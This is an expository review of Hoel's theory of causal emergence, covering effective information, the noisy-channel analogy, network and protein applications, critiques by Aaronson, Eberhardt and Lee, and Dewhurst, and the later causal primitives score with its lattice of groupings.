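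The condition complicates one of the most natural examples, statistical mechanics. Yuan and colleagues call it a typical theory of causal emergence, since only probabilities can describe the collisions of a gas's molecules, while exact equations relate its temperature and pressure. But in classical mechanics, the exact positions and velocities of the molecules fix a single past and a single future, so the theory allows no gain over that level. It allows one only if the microscale is a less complete description, such as a table of collision probabilities. *Consilience in Causation* accepts this kind of starting point. It describes the theory as relative to scale, so the "microscale" in neuroscience could be individual synapses. The same paper also finds causal emergence with other measures of causation, which suggests that the effect is not peculiar to EI.

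Hoel and his co-authors accept both supervenience and Kim's exclusion principle, but they argue from these calculations that the level with the highest EI should count as the causal one. On their view, a macroscale with higher EI than the microscale excludes and "supersedes" it.

The macroscale of the four-state chain scores 1 bit and the microscale 0.81, but it doesn't follow that causation happens at only one of them. That conclusion also requires the exclusion principle, which many defenders of higher-level causes reject. Hoel himself has since developed a theory that divides causation among levels instead of assigning it all to one.

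### Macroscales as codes for a noisy channel

In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel compares causation with communication to explain how a smaller description can have more information. A noisy channel, such as a telephone line, turns inputs into outputs with certain probabilities, so a table like a transition matrix can describe it. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed that how much information gets through depends on how often the sender uses each input. The channel's capacity is the highest mutual information that any choice of input frequencies can achieve.

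Suppose someone uses the four-state chain to send the message 001011010011. For each transition, they set the chain to a state, and a receiver reads the state that follows. With a microscale code, each of the four states stands for a different pair of digits, so the twelve digits take six transitions. But each transition loses 1.19 of its 2 bits on average, so the message arrives full of errors. With a macroscale code, states 1, 2 and 3 all stand for 0, and state 4 stands for 1. The message takes twelve transitions and arrives without errors. This code uses the channel's full capacity of 1 bit per transition.

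The extra 0.19 bits come from changing how often the experimenter sets each state, while the wiring of the chain stays the same. The receiver can learn only whether the sender chose state 4. When all four states are equally frequent, state 4 comes up a quarter of the time, and learning whether it did gives 0.81 bits. When A and B are equally frequent, state 4 comes up half the time, and learning the same thing gives 1 bit. Critics have concentrated on this change in frequencies. One of them, Aaronson, argues in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the weights on the macrostates should follow from the weights on the microstates.

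Hoel defines a system's causal capacity as the highest EI that any permitted model of it achieves. Causal capacity cannot exceed channel capacity, because a sender may use any frequencies, while a modeller is limited to those that some permitted model produces.

The gap between causal capacity and channel capacity depends on which models are permitted. Besides groupings, Hoel permits models that leave out some states or parts, hide the inner workings of a part, or fix its starting condition. In one of his examples, six of eight states lead to any of the eight at random, and the other two always lead back to themselves. The EI of the whole system is 0.63 bits, but a model that includes only the two stable states has 1 bit. In a larger circuit, causal capacity came closer to channel capacity with each additional kind of modelling choice he allowed.

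The freedom to leave out states makes the result less impressive. A model of two states out of eight does not describe the other six, and if modellers may leave out the noisy states, it is hardly surprising that the rest are reliable. Groupings that cover every state, like A and B, are better evidence for the theory because leaving states out cannot have raised their scores.

### Networks

Many systems are easier to describe as networks than as lists of states. Klein and Hoel (2020), in *The emergence of informative higher scales in complex networks*, adapt EI to networks by imagining a walker who moves at random from node to node along the links. Placing the walker on a node replaces an intervention, and the probabilities of its next step form that node's row of the transition matrix. The formula for EI stays the same. EI measures causation only if the links represent real influences or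 interactions, and in a network of correlations it describes only the layout of the links.

For example, in a star-shaped network, a hub links to every outer node, and the outer nodes link only to the hub. A walker on an outer node must go to the hub, but a walker on the hub could go to any outer node. With nine outer nodes, EI is 0.47 bits, and it falls further as the star grows. If a researcher merges all the outer nodes into one, the walker alternates between two nodes, and EI rises to 1 bit. In random networks, EI levels off at −log₂ p as the network grows, where p is the chance that any two nodes have a link. Merging nodes in these networks yields no real gain in EI because there is no structure underlying the noise.

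Merging nodes could distort how a walker moves through the rest of the network, so Klein and Hoel compared the walker's expected movements before and after merging in 1,000 simulated networks. Only four networks still showed any mismatch after 1,000 steps.

They then measured the effectiveness of 84 real networks, dividing EI by log₂ of the number of nodes to allow comparison across sizes. Technological networks, such as power grids and airline routes, had the highest effectiveness on average, and biological networks had the lowest. To look for macroscales, they took samples of 50 to 200 nodes from the biological and technological networks and merged neighbouring nodes as long as this raised EI. The biological samples gained significantly more EI. Because the method builds groups one merger at a time, it can miss the best grouping, so the gains are more useful for comparing the two kinds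 of network than for estimating the maximum gain in either.

### Proteins in 1,840 species

The proteins in a cell also form a network, in which two proteins are linked if they can interact, for example by binding to each other. Klein, Hoel and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution and emergence*, analysed such networks for 1,539 species of bacteria, 111 archaea and 190 eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Together, the networks contain more than 8.7 million interactions. The main statistical tests included only species whose networks drew on more than 1,000 publications, which left too few archaea to compare.

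Effectiveness averaged 0.77 in bacteria and 0.72 in eukaryotes. The lower figure for eukaryotes is surprising, since one might expect evolution to have made the machinery of cells more precise over time. But merging nodes also increased EI more in eukaryotes, even after adjusting for network size. The researchers conclude that eukaryotic networks are noisier in their details and more informative at a higher scale.

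They suggest an advantage that evolution might have favoured. A network with precise, one-to-one links transmits signals reliably but fails easily if a mutation removes a protein, while one with many overlapping links survives such losses but is imprecise. If the overlap lies inside groups of proteins that act together as units, a cell could have both benefits. To test this, they removed nodes at random and measured how well the network stayed connected. Resilience averaged 0.543 when the removed nodes belonged to merged groups and 0.331 when they did not.

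The number of links each protein has does not seem to explain the pattern. When the links were shuffled so that each protein kept its number of links, the networks showed at most 3% of the original causal emergence.

The noise in these networks is harder to interpret. The data record which proteins can interact but not how often, so the authors assume that a protein is equally likely to interact with each of its partners. A protein with fifty known partners therefore counts as very noisy, even if conditions in the cell always determine which one it binds to. The authors report that their results held up when they weighted the interactions differently, but they say that real binding probabilities could change the analysis. The study is good evidence that eukaryotic networks have more structure of the kind that raises EI, but much weaker evidence about what causes what inside a cell. It also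 does not show that natural selection favoured macroscales, because the authors' explanation relies partly on random changes that may have made the details noisier without any benefit.

Researchers have also applied EI to ant colonies and artificial neural networks. Yuan and colleagues describe work on how noise spreads among ants with different tasks. They also describe a study that followed neural networks during training, using EI to estimate how strongly the nodes and links in each layer influenced the network's later processing.

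## Interventions on higher-level variables

To calculate EI at a macroscale, a researcher has to set the system to a macrostate. Doing so always puts the system into a particular microstate, and the effect may depend on which one. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, illustrates this with a hypothetical example. Researchers find that high cholesterol is correlated with heart disease, so they recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Different diets change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so trials of these diets give conflicting results.

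| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In this example, 48% of the population has heart disease. Setting someone's total cholesterol to medium could lower their risk to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on how a doctor does it. Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. They think an honest forecaster would give both figures, weight them by how likely each way of intervening is, or admit that the answer is unknown. A randomised trial would produce a single figure, and its results would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might have had the opposite effect on the heart.

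Whether an intervention is ambiguous also depends on the effect being studied. In a second version of the example, both ways of having medium cholesterol carry a 30% risk of heart disease, so it no longer matters which one the doctor brings about. It still matters for another disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL but only 20% of people with low HDL, so total cholesterol is a good variable for predicting heart disease but not this other disease.

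### Two choices of weights

Hoel avoids the ambiguity by stipulating that the microstates within a macrostate have equal weight. In the first version of the cholesterol example, this gives medium cholesterol a risk of 45%. A different weighting would give a different risk. Among people who already have medium cholesterol, the risk is 61%, because the harmful combination is more common than the protective one.

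This kind of grouping does lower EI when the microstates differ enough. If a researcher sets the four combinations of HDL and LDL equally often, they carry 0.21 bits of information about heart disease. The three levels of total cholesterol, also set equally often, carry only 0.01 bits. In the second version, where both kinds of medium cholesterol have the same effect, grouping them raises EI from 0.22 to 0.28 bits.

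The calculation requires choosing how often to use each microstate within a macrostate and, separately, how often to set each macrostate. Hoel uses equal weights for both. Aaronson objects to the weights on the macrostates, while Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object to both in *Causal Emergence*.

### Aaronson's objection

Aaronson uses a system with eight states, in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1 and state 8 leads to itself. If all eight states are equally frequent, the present state gives 0.54 bits of information about the next one. If states 1 to 7 are grouped into macrostate A, state 8 forms macrostate B, and the two macrostates are equally frequent, the figure rises to 1 bit. Aaronson calls this "a normalization issue". The two scores come from different experiments, because setting the microstates equally often puts the system in A seven times out of eight, while setting the macrostates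 equally often puts it there half the time.

If the same experiment supplies both scores, the macroscale can never win. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Let X be the present microstate, M the macrostate it belongs to and Y the next state. Since X fixes M, the information splits into two parts:

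I(X;Y) = I(M;Y) + I(X;Y|M)

The last term is what knowing the exact microstate adds to knowing the macrostate. It is zero or positive. The same reasoning applies to grouping the next states, so a macroscale can at best equal the microscale.

In the four-state chain, setting A and B equally often means setting states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/6 each and state 4 with probability 1/2. The next state then has the same four probabilities, with an entropy of 1.79 bits. Starting in state 1, 2 or 3, which happens half the time, leaves log₂ 3 bits of uncertainty about the next state, and starting in state 4 leaves none, so the average uncertainty is 0.79 bits. The microscale therefore carries 1.79 − 0.79 = 1 bit, the same as the macroscale.

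| How often each state is set | Microscale | Macroscale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States 1 to 4 equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A and B equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The reported gain of 0.19 bits comes from comparing the microscale in the first row with the macroscale in the second, and there is no gain within either row.

The same thing happens in the noiseless circuit of six AND gates, where the microscale also reaches 3 bits when each pair is on half the time. In Hoel's eight-state chain with differing rows, the microscale even carries more information than the macroscale, 1.15 bits against 1, when A and B are equally frequent. The differences between the seven rows help predict the next state, and the grouping discards them.

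James R. Lee, commenting on Aaronson's post, asked which future event anyone could predict better from a macroscale description than from the microscale one. There is no such event in these systems, because anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate and make the same prediction.

### Hoel's reply

Hoel replied in the comments under Aaronson's post that each level needs its own interventions. A researcher studying how a drug weakens the connection between two neurons would make the first neuron fire in half the trials and stay silent in the other half. Hoel argued that under Aaronson's proposal, she would first have to find out how many subatomic states count as firing and how many as silence, then weight her trials accordingly.

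He is right that this would measure the connection badly. If a light switch had seven times as many atomic arrangements for "up" as for "down", the weighting would give switch and bulb a score of 0.54 bits, even if the bulb never failed. Counting atomic arrangements would bring back the kind of dependence on frequencies that EI was meant to avoid.

A researcher can also make the comparison in the other direction, without counting atoms, by keeping the equal weights on A and B and applying them to the microscale (second row of the table). The microscale transition matrix gives the probability of what follows each state, regardless of how often anyone sets that state, so an experimenter can use any frequencies she likes. That is the reply to a defender who might object that this comparison treats the microscale as if it were a macroscale.

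Hoel also denied that his theory conflicts with the data processing inequality. He argued that the inequality limits what a receiver can extract from a message that has already arrived, whereas a macroscale is like a code, which changes what the sender puts in. He compared his result with Shannon's theorem on noisy channels, which doesn't violate the inequality either. Hoel is right that there is no conflict, because the two scores rest on different inputs, but Aaronson was objecting to that very difference. Also, in Shannon's theory capacity is a property of the channel, and a good code only lets a sender use the capacity the channel already has. The comparison with codes therefore supports the claim that A and B are good variables to set and to read, but gives little support to the claim that they have causal power the microscale lacks.

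Giving the macrostates equal weights also needs a justification. Aaronson pointed out that interventions could follow many other distributions. Another commenter, Jacques Distler, added that when a quantity has infinitely many values, no distribution stands out as the uniform one. For instance, if a researcher chooses a pipe's radius uniformly between 1 and 2 centimetres, its cross-sectional area is not uniformly distributed, so she has to decide which of the two to treat as the variable.

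Hoel considered a version of this worry in 2017, writing that the experimenter's interventions reveal a causal structure that already exists, and that nature may sometimes supply inputs in suitable proportions. Eberhardt and Lee reply that this makes causal emergence only a potential of the system. The system may never realise it, just as an inexperienced sender may never use a channel to its capacity, and whether it does is an empirical question. The four-state chain is an extreme case, because if it starts in A and nobody interferes, it stays in A forever, and a record of its behaviour contains 0 bits about the next state at either level.

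One of the paper's reviewers saw nothing wrong with Hoel's choice, but thought it restricted the theory to questions about what a mechanism could do, rather than what a system is actually doing. That distinction seems fair. An engineer testing a component usually wants to know what it could do, while a neuroscientist with recordings of a sleeping brain may want to know what that brain was actually doing.

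Aaronson accepts higher-level causes. He says he scratched his nose because it itched, and that a dropped rock falls both because someone let go of it and because spacetime is curved. Which answer is best depends on who is asking. He rejects the exclusion principle, which Hoel needs for his claim that the best scale excludes the others. Hoel also makes the weaker claim that even if causal explanations depend on the question, EI can help to choose a scale, because most questions do not settle which one to use. Aaronson wanted to know what else follows if EI peaks at a certain scale. A good answer would be an example in which the scale with the highest EI was also the best one for some independent purpose, such as controlling the system.

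### Macrostates that mix different causes

*Causal Emergence* examines Hoel's 2017 account of setting a macrostate, which averages over the effects of its microstates. This causes no problem when the microstates all have the same effect. Eberhardt and Lee imagine a macrostate with two microstates, one of which kills an animal in a cage while the other leaves it alive. They object that Hoel's average makes the animal half-dead. One could read the average as a 50% chance of death, which would be a sensible forecast for someone who picks a microstate at random, but it would not help someone who knows which microstate she will produce.

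On Hoel's definition, using a thermostat to set a room's temperature means averaging over every arrangement of molecules with that temperature, including some in which a few molecules have most of the energy. Eberhardt and Lee think it more realistic that the intervention produces one particular arrangement, perhaps the one closest to the room's actual state. List and Menzies similarly judge higher-level causes by what would happen in circumstances close to the actual ones.

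Another of the paper's reviewers explained why averaging over different patients, as medical trials do, is less of a problem than averaging over different versions of a treatment. Patients can respond differently to one treatment without causing trouble for a causal model. Mixing versions of the treatment is worse because causal models assume that the effect of setting a variable does not depend on how one sets it.

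How different can two microstates be if maximising EI still puts them together? Eberhardt and Lee searched numerically and found three-state systems in which the rows of two grouped states differed by a total of 0.8, where the largest possible difference is 2. They also found that a slight change in one row could undo the grouping, even though the two states still resembled each other more than either resembled the third. Here is a simpler system with the same fault:

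| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The microscale has an EI of 0.73 bits. Grouping states 1 and 2 raises it to 0.76 bits, and every other grouping has an EI close to zero, so the theory selects {1,2} and {3}. According to the macroscale table, the system leaves {1,2} one time in ten, but it never leaves from state 1 and leaves from state 2 one time in five. Anyone who sets the system to {1,2} therefore needs to know which of the two states they have chosen. This is a milder form of the cholesterol problem.

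Not every example of Hoel's has this fault. Eberhardt and Lee say that his eight-state chain with differing rows groups together states with quite different effects, which is true if the effect is the exact next microstate. But if the effect is the next macrostate, setting the system to A has only one possible result, because all seven states in that group lead back to it with certainty. Eberhardt and Lee recognise that how finely causes need to be described depends on how finely the effect is described. Predicting exactly where a football will cross the goal line takes a detailed description of the kick, while a goalkeeper who only has to choose left or right can manage with a rough one. They would therefore let researchers group causes and effects separately, whereas Hoel's theory applies one grouping to both.

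### Coarse-graining over time

Eberhardt and Lee's other main objection is that the macroscale and microscale give different predictions over several steps. Suppose the three-state system above is equally likely to start in state 1 or state 2, and we want the probability that it is still in {1,2} after two steps. Coarse-graining first and then applying the macroscale table twice gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Calculating both steps at the microscale and then coarse-graining gives 0.78. The gap widens with time. After ten steps, the macroscale table gives 0.35 and the microscale gives 0.25.

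The macroscale table goes wrong because it treats states 1 and 2 as equally likely at every step. After one step from an equal start, the system is twice as likely to be in state 2 as in state 1, and it can leave the pair only from state 2.

In Eberhardt and Lee's terms, abstraction does not commute with marginalisation, which here means leaving out the intermediate step. In their three-state example, one order of operations keeps all three states separate and the other merges two of them, so the two orders produce different macrostates. They report that most transition matrices behave this way. If so, a macroscale chosen by EI may depend as much on how often the researcher takes measurements as on the system.

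Both the ambiguity and the mismatch over time disappear if all the microstates in a group have the same chance of moving to any given group. How an experimenter mixes the microstates then makes no difference to the next macrostate. The four-state chain and both of Hoel's eight-state chains meet this condition, but maximising EI doesn't guarantee it, as the three-state system shows. These objections therefore count against using EI to choose macroscales, and much less against the macroscales that meet the condition. Hoel's more recent work requires some form of this condition. Meeting it doesn't answer Aaronson's objection, however, because the experimenter still has to decide how often to set A and how often to set B.

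Eberhardt and Lee also ask why only one macroscale should qualify. Economists, biologists and chemists all find causes, and the systems they study depend on one another in layers. A theory that picks the grouping with the highest EI does not account for the layers in between.

### Real patterns

Dewhurst (2021), in *Causal emergence from effective information*, accepts that a macroscale can be more informative than its microscale but concludes that the emergence is only epistemic. Epistemic emergence means a higher-level description helps people explain or predict more, given their limits. Ontological emergence would mean something new exists at the higher level, such as a causal power that the parts lack.

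Dewhurst points out that every intervention on a macrostate is also an intervention on a microstate, so if the macroscale had more causal power, he would expect a corresponding change at the microscale. He finds none. Grouping three of the four-state chain's states changes only the chain's description. Aaronson's calculation supports this, since the same set of interventions on the chain gives the same score in bits at both scales.

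Dewhurst does not think this makes the macroscale an illusion. He suggests that causally emergent macroscales are what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "real patterns", meaning higher-level descriptions that track regularities better than lower-level ones do. He borrows a stricter definition from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, on which a pattern is real if it meets two conditions:

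- Someone in a physically possible position could use it to make predictions beyond the data already in hand.
- It describes some structure more efficiently than a bit map, which records every detail separately, and some aspect of that structure can't be tracked without it.

A full microscale record of 1,000 steps of the four-state chain, starting from state 1, takes about 1,585 bits, because each step is a random choice among three states. The statement that the system stays in A takes one line and also correctly predicts the next thousand steps. It is shorter partly because it leaves out which of the three states occurred at each step, so it is efficient only for someone who doesn't need to know that.

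Ladyman and Ross hold that some patterns are objectively more efficient than others. The philosopher Holly Andersen, whose work Dewhurst also draws on, agrees that the patterns are objective but allows that people with different goals may pick out different ones. Dewhurst thinks Hoel's measure could provide a formal way to compare them. "Epistemic" therefore doesn't have to mean arbitrary, because once someone has fixed the variables and the weights, a description's EI doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

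A defender of causal emergence could accept nearly all of this and dispute only the last step. Dewhurst assumes that causal power is something more than the pattern of what depends on what. If causation is only that pattern, a macroscale with stronger dependencies has more causation in the only sense there is. Dewhurst allows for this possibility, which he calls a deflationary kind of ontological emergence. But this is a weaker claim, and a reductionist like Aaronson would find very little in it to deny.

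Another defence does not use EI. Hoel's claim that an incoming signal is sufficient to make a neuron fire involves no weights. Likewise, A leads to A with certainty however an experimenter mixes states 1, 2 and 3. A critic can reply that state 1 is also sufficient for A. The defender must then rely on Yablo's point that state 1 contains detail the effect didn't require. This is a reason to cite A as the cause whatever weights are chosen, but it does not show that the macroscale has more bits than the microscale.

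## The second theory, which divides causation among levels

The first theory treats the single scale with the highest EI as the causal one. Hoel was never quite satisfied with this. In *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, an essay for general readers in The Intrinsic Perspective, he points out that a computer can be described by its logic gates, its machine code or its operating system, and that all three descriptions seem valid. He published a replacement, Causal Emergence 2.0, as a preprint in March 2025. That October, *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extended it to every possible grouping of a system's states. The new theory leaves the number of states out of the score and can divide causation among several scales.

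### Sufficiency, necessity and CP

Hoel starts from two probabilities. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is the probability that e follows c. The necessity of c for e is 1 minus the probability that e follows when the system is in some other state:

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | not c)

In the four-state chain, state 1 has a sufficiency of 1/3 for state 2. If a researcher instead sets the chain to states 2, 3 and 4 equally often, state 2 follows with probability 2/9, so the necessity of state 1 is 7/9. States 2 and 3 are perfect substitutes for state 1, and its necessity is high only because state 2 is an unlikely result whichever state the researcher sets. Adding sufficiency and necessity and subtracting 1 gives 1/9. For macrostate A leading to A, sufficiency and necessity are both 1, so the same calculation gives 1.

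Determinism and degeneracy, which the first theory already used, generalise these ideas with entropy. Determinism is high when causes are sufficient for their effects, and degeneracy is low when causes are necessary for them. The causal primitives score (CP) combines the two:

CP = determinism − degeneracy = EI / log₂ n

CP is the same quantity as effectiveness in the first theory, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The four-state chain has a CP of 0.41, and its grouping into A and B has a CP of 1. Hoel's light switch and dial both have a CP of 1, although the dial has a much higher EI.

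Jansma and Hoel illustrate the score with a six-state system whose microscale has a CP of 0.63. One way of sorting the states into three groups lowers the CP to 0.13, because the resulting table is mostly noise. Another, which puts the states into well-chosen pairs, raises it to 0.84. Under the first theory, which selects the scale with the highest EI, the microscale would have ranked above those pairs. Multiplying each CP by log₂ n gives an EI of 1.63 bits for the microscale and only 1.33 bits for the pairs.

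### How each level gets its credit

The possible groupings of a system's states form a lattice, with the microscale at the bottom and a single group containing every state at the top. One grouping lies below another if you can merge some of its groups to get the other. For example, {1,2}, {3}, {4} lies below {1,2,3}, {4}, but not below {1,3}, {2,4}. Eight states have 4,140 groupings. Treating all of them as causes is a problem because every event would have thousands of explanations.

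Jansma and Hoel calculate the CP of every grouping and compare it with the best score among all the groupings below it. If it is higher, the grouping gets credit for the difference. If not, it gets nothing. Applied to the four-state chain, the rule gives these results:

| Grouping | CP | Best CP below it | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every state separate | 0.41 | none | 0.41 |
| Two of states 1, 2 and 3 together, the rest separate (three groupings) | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.17 each |
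| {1,2,3} and {4} | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| The other ten | 0.08 or less | 0.41 or more | 0 |

The microscale keeps its full score, and A and B get credit only for what they add. Hoel therefore no longer needs the exclusion principle, because the macroscale now supplements the microscale instead of superseding it. Someone like Kim, who thinks of causation as production, would still ask why a higher score on this measure means that anything more is produced.

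The credits in the chain add up to 1.35, because three different groupings each get credit for the same kind of improvement. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the credits do not generally sum to 1, and they suggest that later versions might use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The middle row of the table shows a credit of 0.17 for grouping state 1 with state 2 and leaving out state 3, even though all three states behave identically and nothing seems causally special about that grouping.

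The rule gives more intuitive results in a five-state example, which has one starting state, two states that alternate, and two in which the system ends up. Only five of the 52 possible groupings, including the microscale, receive any credit. The grouping with the largest gain divides the states into start, cycle and end, which is how most people would describe the system.

Coarse levels can also receive no credit at all. In one of Hoel's examples, an eight-state system has a CP of 0.66, and four of its states are interchangeable. Grouping those four raises CP to 1, the maximum, so every coarser grouping above that one receives no credit, however reliable it is. The same would happen in an ideal computer whose circuits never made errors or erased information. The circuits would already score 1, so the machine code and operating system would receive no credit. Real circuits do erase information,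 so a real computer's higher levels can receive some credit, but only to the extent that the circuits score below 1.

### Emergent complexity

In the 2025 preprint, Hoel follows a single path up the lattice, from the microscale to the scale with the highest CP, and records the gain at each step. He divides each gain by the total and defines emergent complexity as the entropy of the resulting shares. In the four-state chain, the path goes through one of the intermediate groupings to A and B. The two steps account for 29% and 71% of the gain, so the emergent complexity is 0.87 bits. Two equal gains would give 1 bit, and a single gain would give 0.

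Hoel compares two systems of eight states, each eventually merged into two groups of four. In the first, the members of each group are interchangeable, and the last merger brings most of the gain. In the second, one member of each group behaves differently from the other three, and more of the gain comes at intermediate scales. Hoel's preprint gives an emergent complexity of 1.67 bits for the first system and 2.07 bits for the second. The journal version raises the second figure to 2.56 bits, which keeps the ranking but more than doubles the difference.

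Emergent complexity measures how evenly the gains in CP are spread, not their total size. The more complex of these two systems gains a total of only 0.13, while the simpler one gains 0.27.

Jansma and Hoel also grew networks of 40 nodes and treated each node as a state. They varied how strongly each new node preferred to link to nodes that already had many links. The credit clustered near the microscale when this preference was weak and moved towards the top of the lattice when it was strong. It was most widely spread, and differed most between groupings of the same size, near the setting that produces scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have a great many links. This match is suggestive, but it rests on five sample networks at each setting.

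### Systems with one emergent level

The same paper describes how to build a system in which only one grouping above the microscale is credited with causation. The building block is a cycle in which, at each step, the system stays in its current state with probability 0.2 or moves to the next with probability 0.8. Merging part of a cycle makes the table less predictable, but merging all of it produces a state that always leads back to itself.

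For example, in a system of two separate four-state cycles, the microscale has a CP of 0.76. Merging any two states lowers it to 0.72 at best, and merging only one whole cycle gives 0.75. Merging each cycle into a single state gives 1. A designer can set the number of states at the emergent level by choosing how many cycles to include.

Jansma and Hoel think this ability could matter for brain implants that connect people to AI systems. They claim that human autonomy requires the psychological level to contribute to what the brain and body do, and that engineers may need to design for this to prevent a loss of human control. They have shown that one can build a small Markov chain with a chosen emergent level. It is much harder to say whether anyone could do the same for a brain with an implant, or whether a high CP at the psychological level would amount to control.

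### A dozen measures of causation

Causal emergence might be a quirk of EI and its relatives. In *Consilience in Causation*, Renzo Comolatti and Hoel test over a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. Many are closely related. For instance, the philosopher Ellery Eells measured a cause by how much it raises the probability of its effect, and this difference equals sufficiency plus necessity minus 1. Under certain assumptions, three of Pearl's measures are identical to ones others had already proposed.

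The test system has sixteen states in two groups of eight and always jumps from one group to the other. At the macroscale it simply alternates between ON and OFF. Comolatti and Hoel varied how noisy the jumps were and how much their targets overlapped, neither of which affects the macroscale. They also tried three ways of weighting the possible causes:

- equal weights for all states
- the frequencies with which the states occur in the long run
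- equal weights for the actual state and states similar to it, where similar means differing in few binary digits

Equal weights can give silly results if the list of possible causes is too long. Suppose your friend forgets to water your plant and it dies. The Queen of England also failed to water it, so equal weights would make her equally to blame. Comolatti and Hoel reply that equal weights are reasonable once the model includes only relevant possibilities, such as the states of a set of connected logic gates.

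Every measure showed some causal emergence, mostly where the microscale was noisy or its transitions overlapped. This is good evidence that the effect is not peculiar to EI, but weaker evidence about how common causal emergence is, because the authors chose a system whose macroscale is perfectly reliable by design. A few of the measures also provide weak evidence. One counts how many binary digits of the next state change when someone flips a digit of the present state. It showed emergence under every condition, and the authors doubt that it is a suitable measure of causation.

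The one exception was EI with long-run frequencies as weights, which showed no emergence on average. With those weights, EI is ordinary mutual information, which cannot be higher at a macroscale. Comolatti and Hoel respond that mutual information is not generally regarded as a measure of causation.

### What happens with matched distributions

Aaronson had objected that the first theory compares scores from two different experiments. Jansma and Hoel still recommend setting the states of each scale equally often because, as Hoel replied to Aaronson, nobody counts the atoms in a light switch before testing it. But they say that the new theory doesn't depend on this choice, and that the earlier mathematical criticisms therefore don't apply to it.

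Hoel's main example is a system with two blocks of four states, in which each state leads to any of the four states in its own block with equal probability. He uses the system's long-run frequencies at the microscale and adds them up for the macroscale, so both scales describe the same experiment. Grouping each block into one state raises CP but not EI.

The calculation is correct, but the formula for CP explains where the gain comes from. Whatever weights a researcher uses, determinism minus degeneracy equals the mutual information between present and next state, divided by log₂ n. If both scales use matching weights, the mutual information cannot rise. Any increase in CP must therefore come entirely from dividing by a smaller number. None of these papers draws this conclusion, though the exception in *Consilience in Causation* comes close to it. It follows from their formulas by simple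 arithmetic, as these examples show:

| System, with matched weights | Information at the microscale | Information at the macroscale | CP at the microscale | CP at the macroscale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-state chain, A and B equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.50 | 1 |
| Two blocks of four, mixing evenly | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.33 | 1 |
| Two blocks of four, each state staying put 5/8 of the time | 1.45 bits | 1 bit | 0.48 | 1 |
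| Two cycles of four | 2.28 bits | 1 bit | 0.76 | 1 |

Grouping lowers the divisor from 2 to 1 in the chain, which doubles CP, and from 3 to 1 in the evenly mixing blocks, which triples it. The other two systems are more awkward for the theory, because the macroscale carries less information about what happens next but still gets a higher score. In the two cycles, which Jansma and Hoel offer as a model of pure emergence, grouping discards more than half the information.

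Hoel also calculates CP directly from sufficiency and necessity, without entropy or a divisor. In the evenly mixing blocks, this version also rises, from 1/7 at the microscale to 1 at the macroscale. Part of the rise occurs because the macroscale effect is a whole block rather than a particular state. A state has a one in four chance of leading to any particular state in its block, but it is certain to lead to the block itself. If the effect is the next block at both scales, a single state is as sufficient as its block but less necessary. The state's necessity is 4/7, because three of the seven alternatives would have had the same effect, while the block's necessity is 1.

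That remaining gain is the same advantage that redness has over scarletness in Yablo's pigeon example, and it does not come from a divisor or mismatched experiments. It has the same weakness, because it depends on which alternatives someone counts. If the only alternatives are states in the other block, the single state is also fully necessary.

### Defending the divisor

The best defence of dividing by log₂ n is that the strength of a causal relation differs from the amount of information it carries. The dial carries eight times as many bits as the switch, but nobody would say that its connection to the bulb is eight times as strong. The choice of divisor is also principled, because log₂ n is the most information that any system with n states could carry, so CP is the fraction of that maximum which the system achieves. Hoel argues that comparing causation across scales is impossible without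 such a correction.

A smaller divisor doesn't guarantee a higher score either, as the poor grouping of the six-state system shows. A grouping raises CP under matched weights only if it reduces the information by a smaller proportion than it reduces the maximum. The two cycles also suggest a reason to care about such groupings. The system's position within a cycle helps predict the next step, but noise gradually makes it useless for predicting later ones, whereas the system always stays in the same cycle. CP measures only one step, so it doesn't directly test how long information remains useful for prediction.

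A critic can reply that the fraction depends on how finely the modeller divides the states. Suppose a modeller splits each position of a perfect light switch into four interchangeable versions. This produces the system of two evenly mixing blocks, and the score falls from 1 to 1/3 even though the switch itself hasn't changed. A defender could say that the states of a real microscale are physical facts, not a modeller's labels. That is fairly convincing for a digital circuit, where the hardware determines the states, but less so for a brain, where a neuroscientist might start with molecules, synapses or whole neurons.

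CP therefore seems best understood as a measure of efficiency, meaning how much of the detail in a description makes a difference to what happens next. This is a fact about the system and the chosen list of states, and it could help someone choose variables. But Aaronson could accept this fact without accepting that the macroscale has causal power the microscale lacks.

### Known tables and small systems

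The published examples all start with a complete and correct transition matrix. Comolatti and Hoel contrast this with ordinary causal inference, in which researchers must work out what causes what from partial data. In these matrices, each state of the whole system also counts as a single cause, so they don't show which component produced which effect.

Researchers have not settled which groupings should count as valid, either. In the preprint, Hoel used a strict test: he started the system in each possible state, followed it for five steps, and discarded any grouping whose predictions differed at all from those of the microscale. Jansma and Hoel dropped this test, reporting that it made no significant difference to their results, though they do not show the data. In principle, the test can matter. Without it, in the three-state system that showed how EI can group states with different effects,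 the grouping {1,2} and {3} would receive a credit of 0.30, even though the system can leave the pair only from state 2. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) is stricter, counting a rise in EI as emergence only if someone has specified a valid map from one level's dynamics to the other's.

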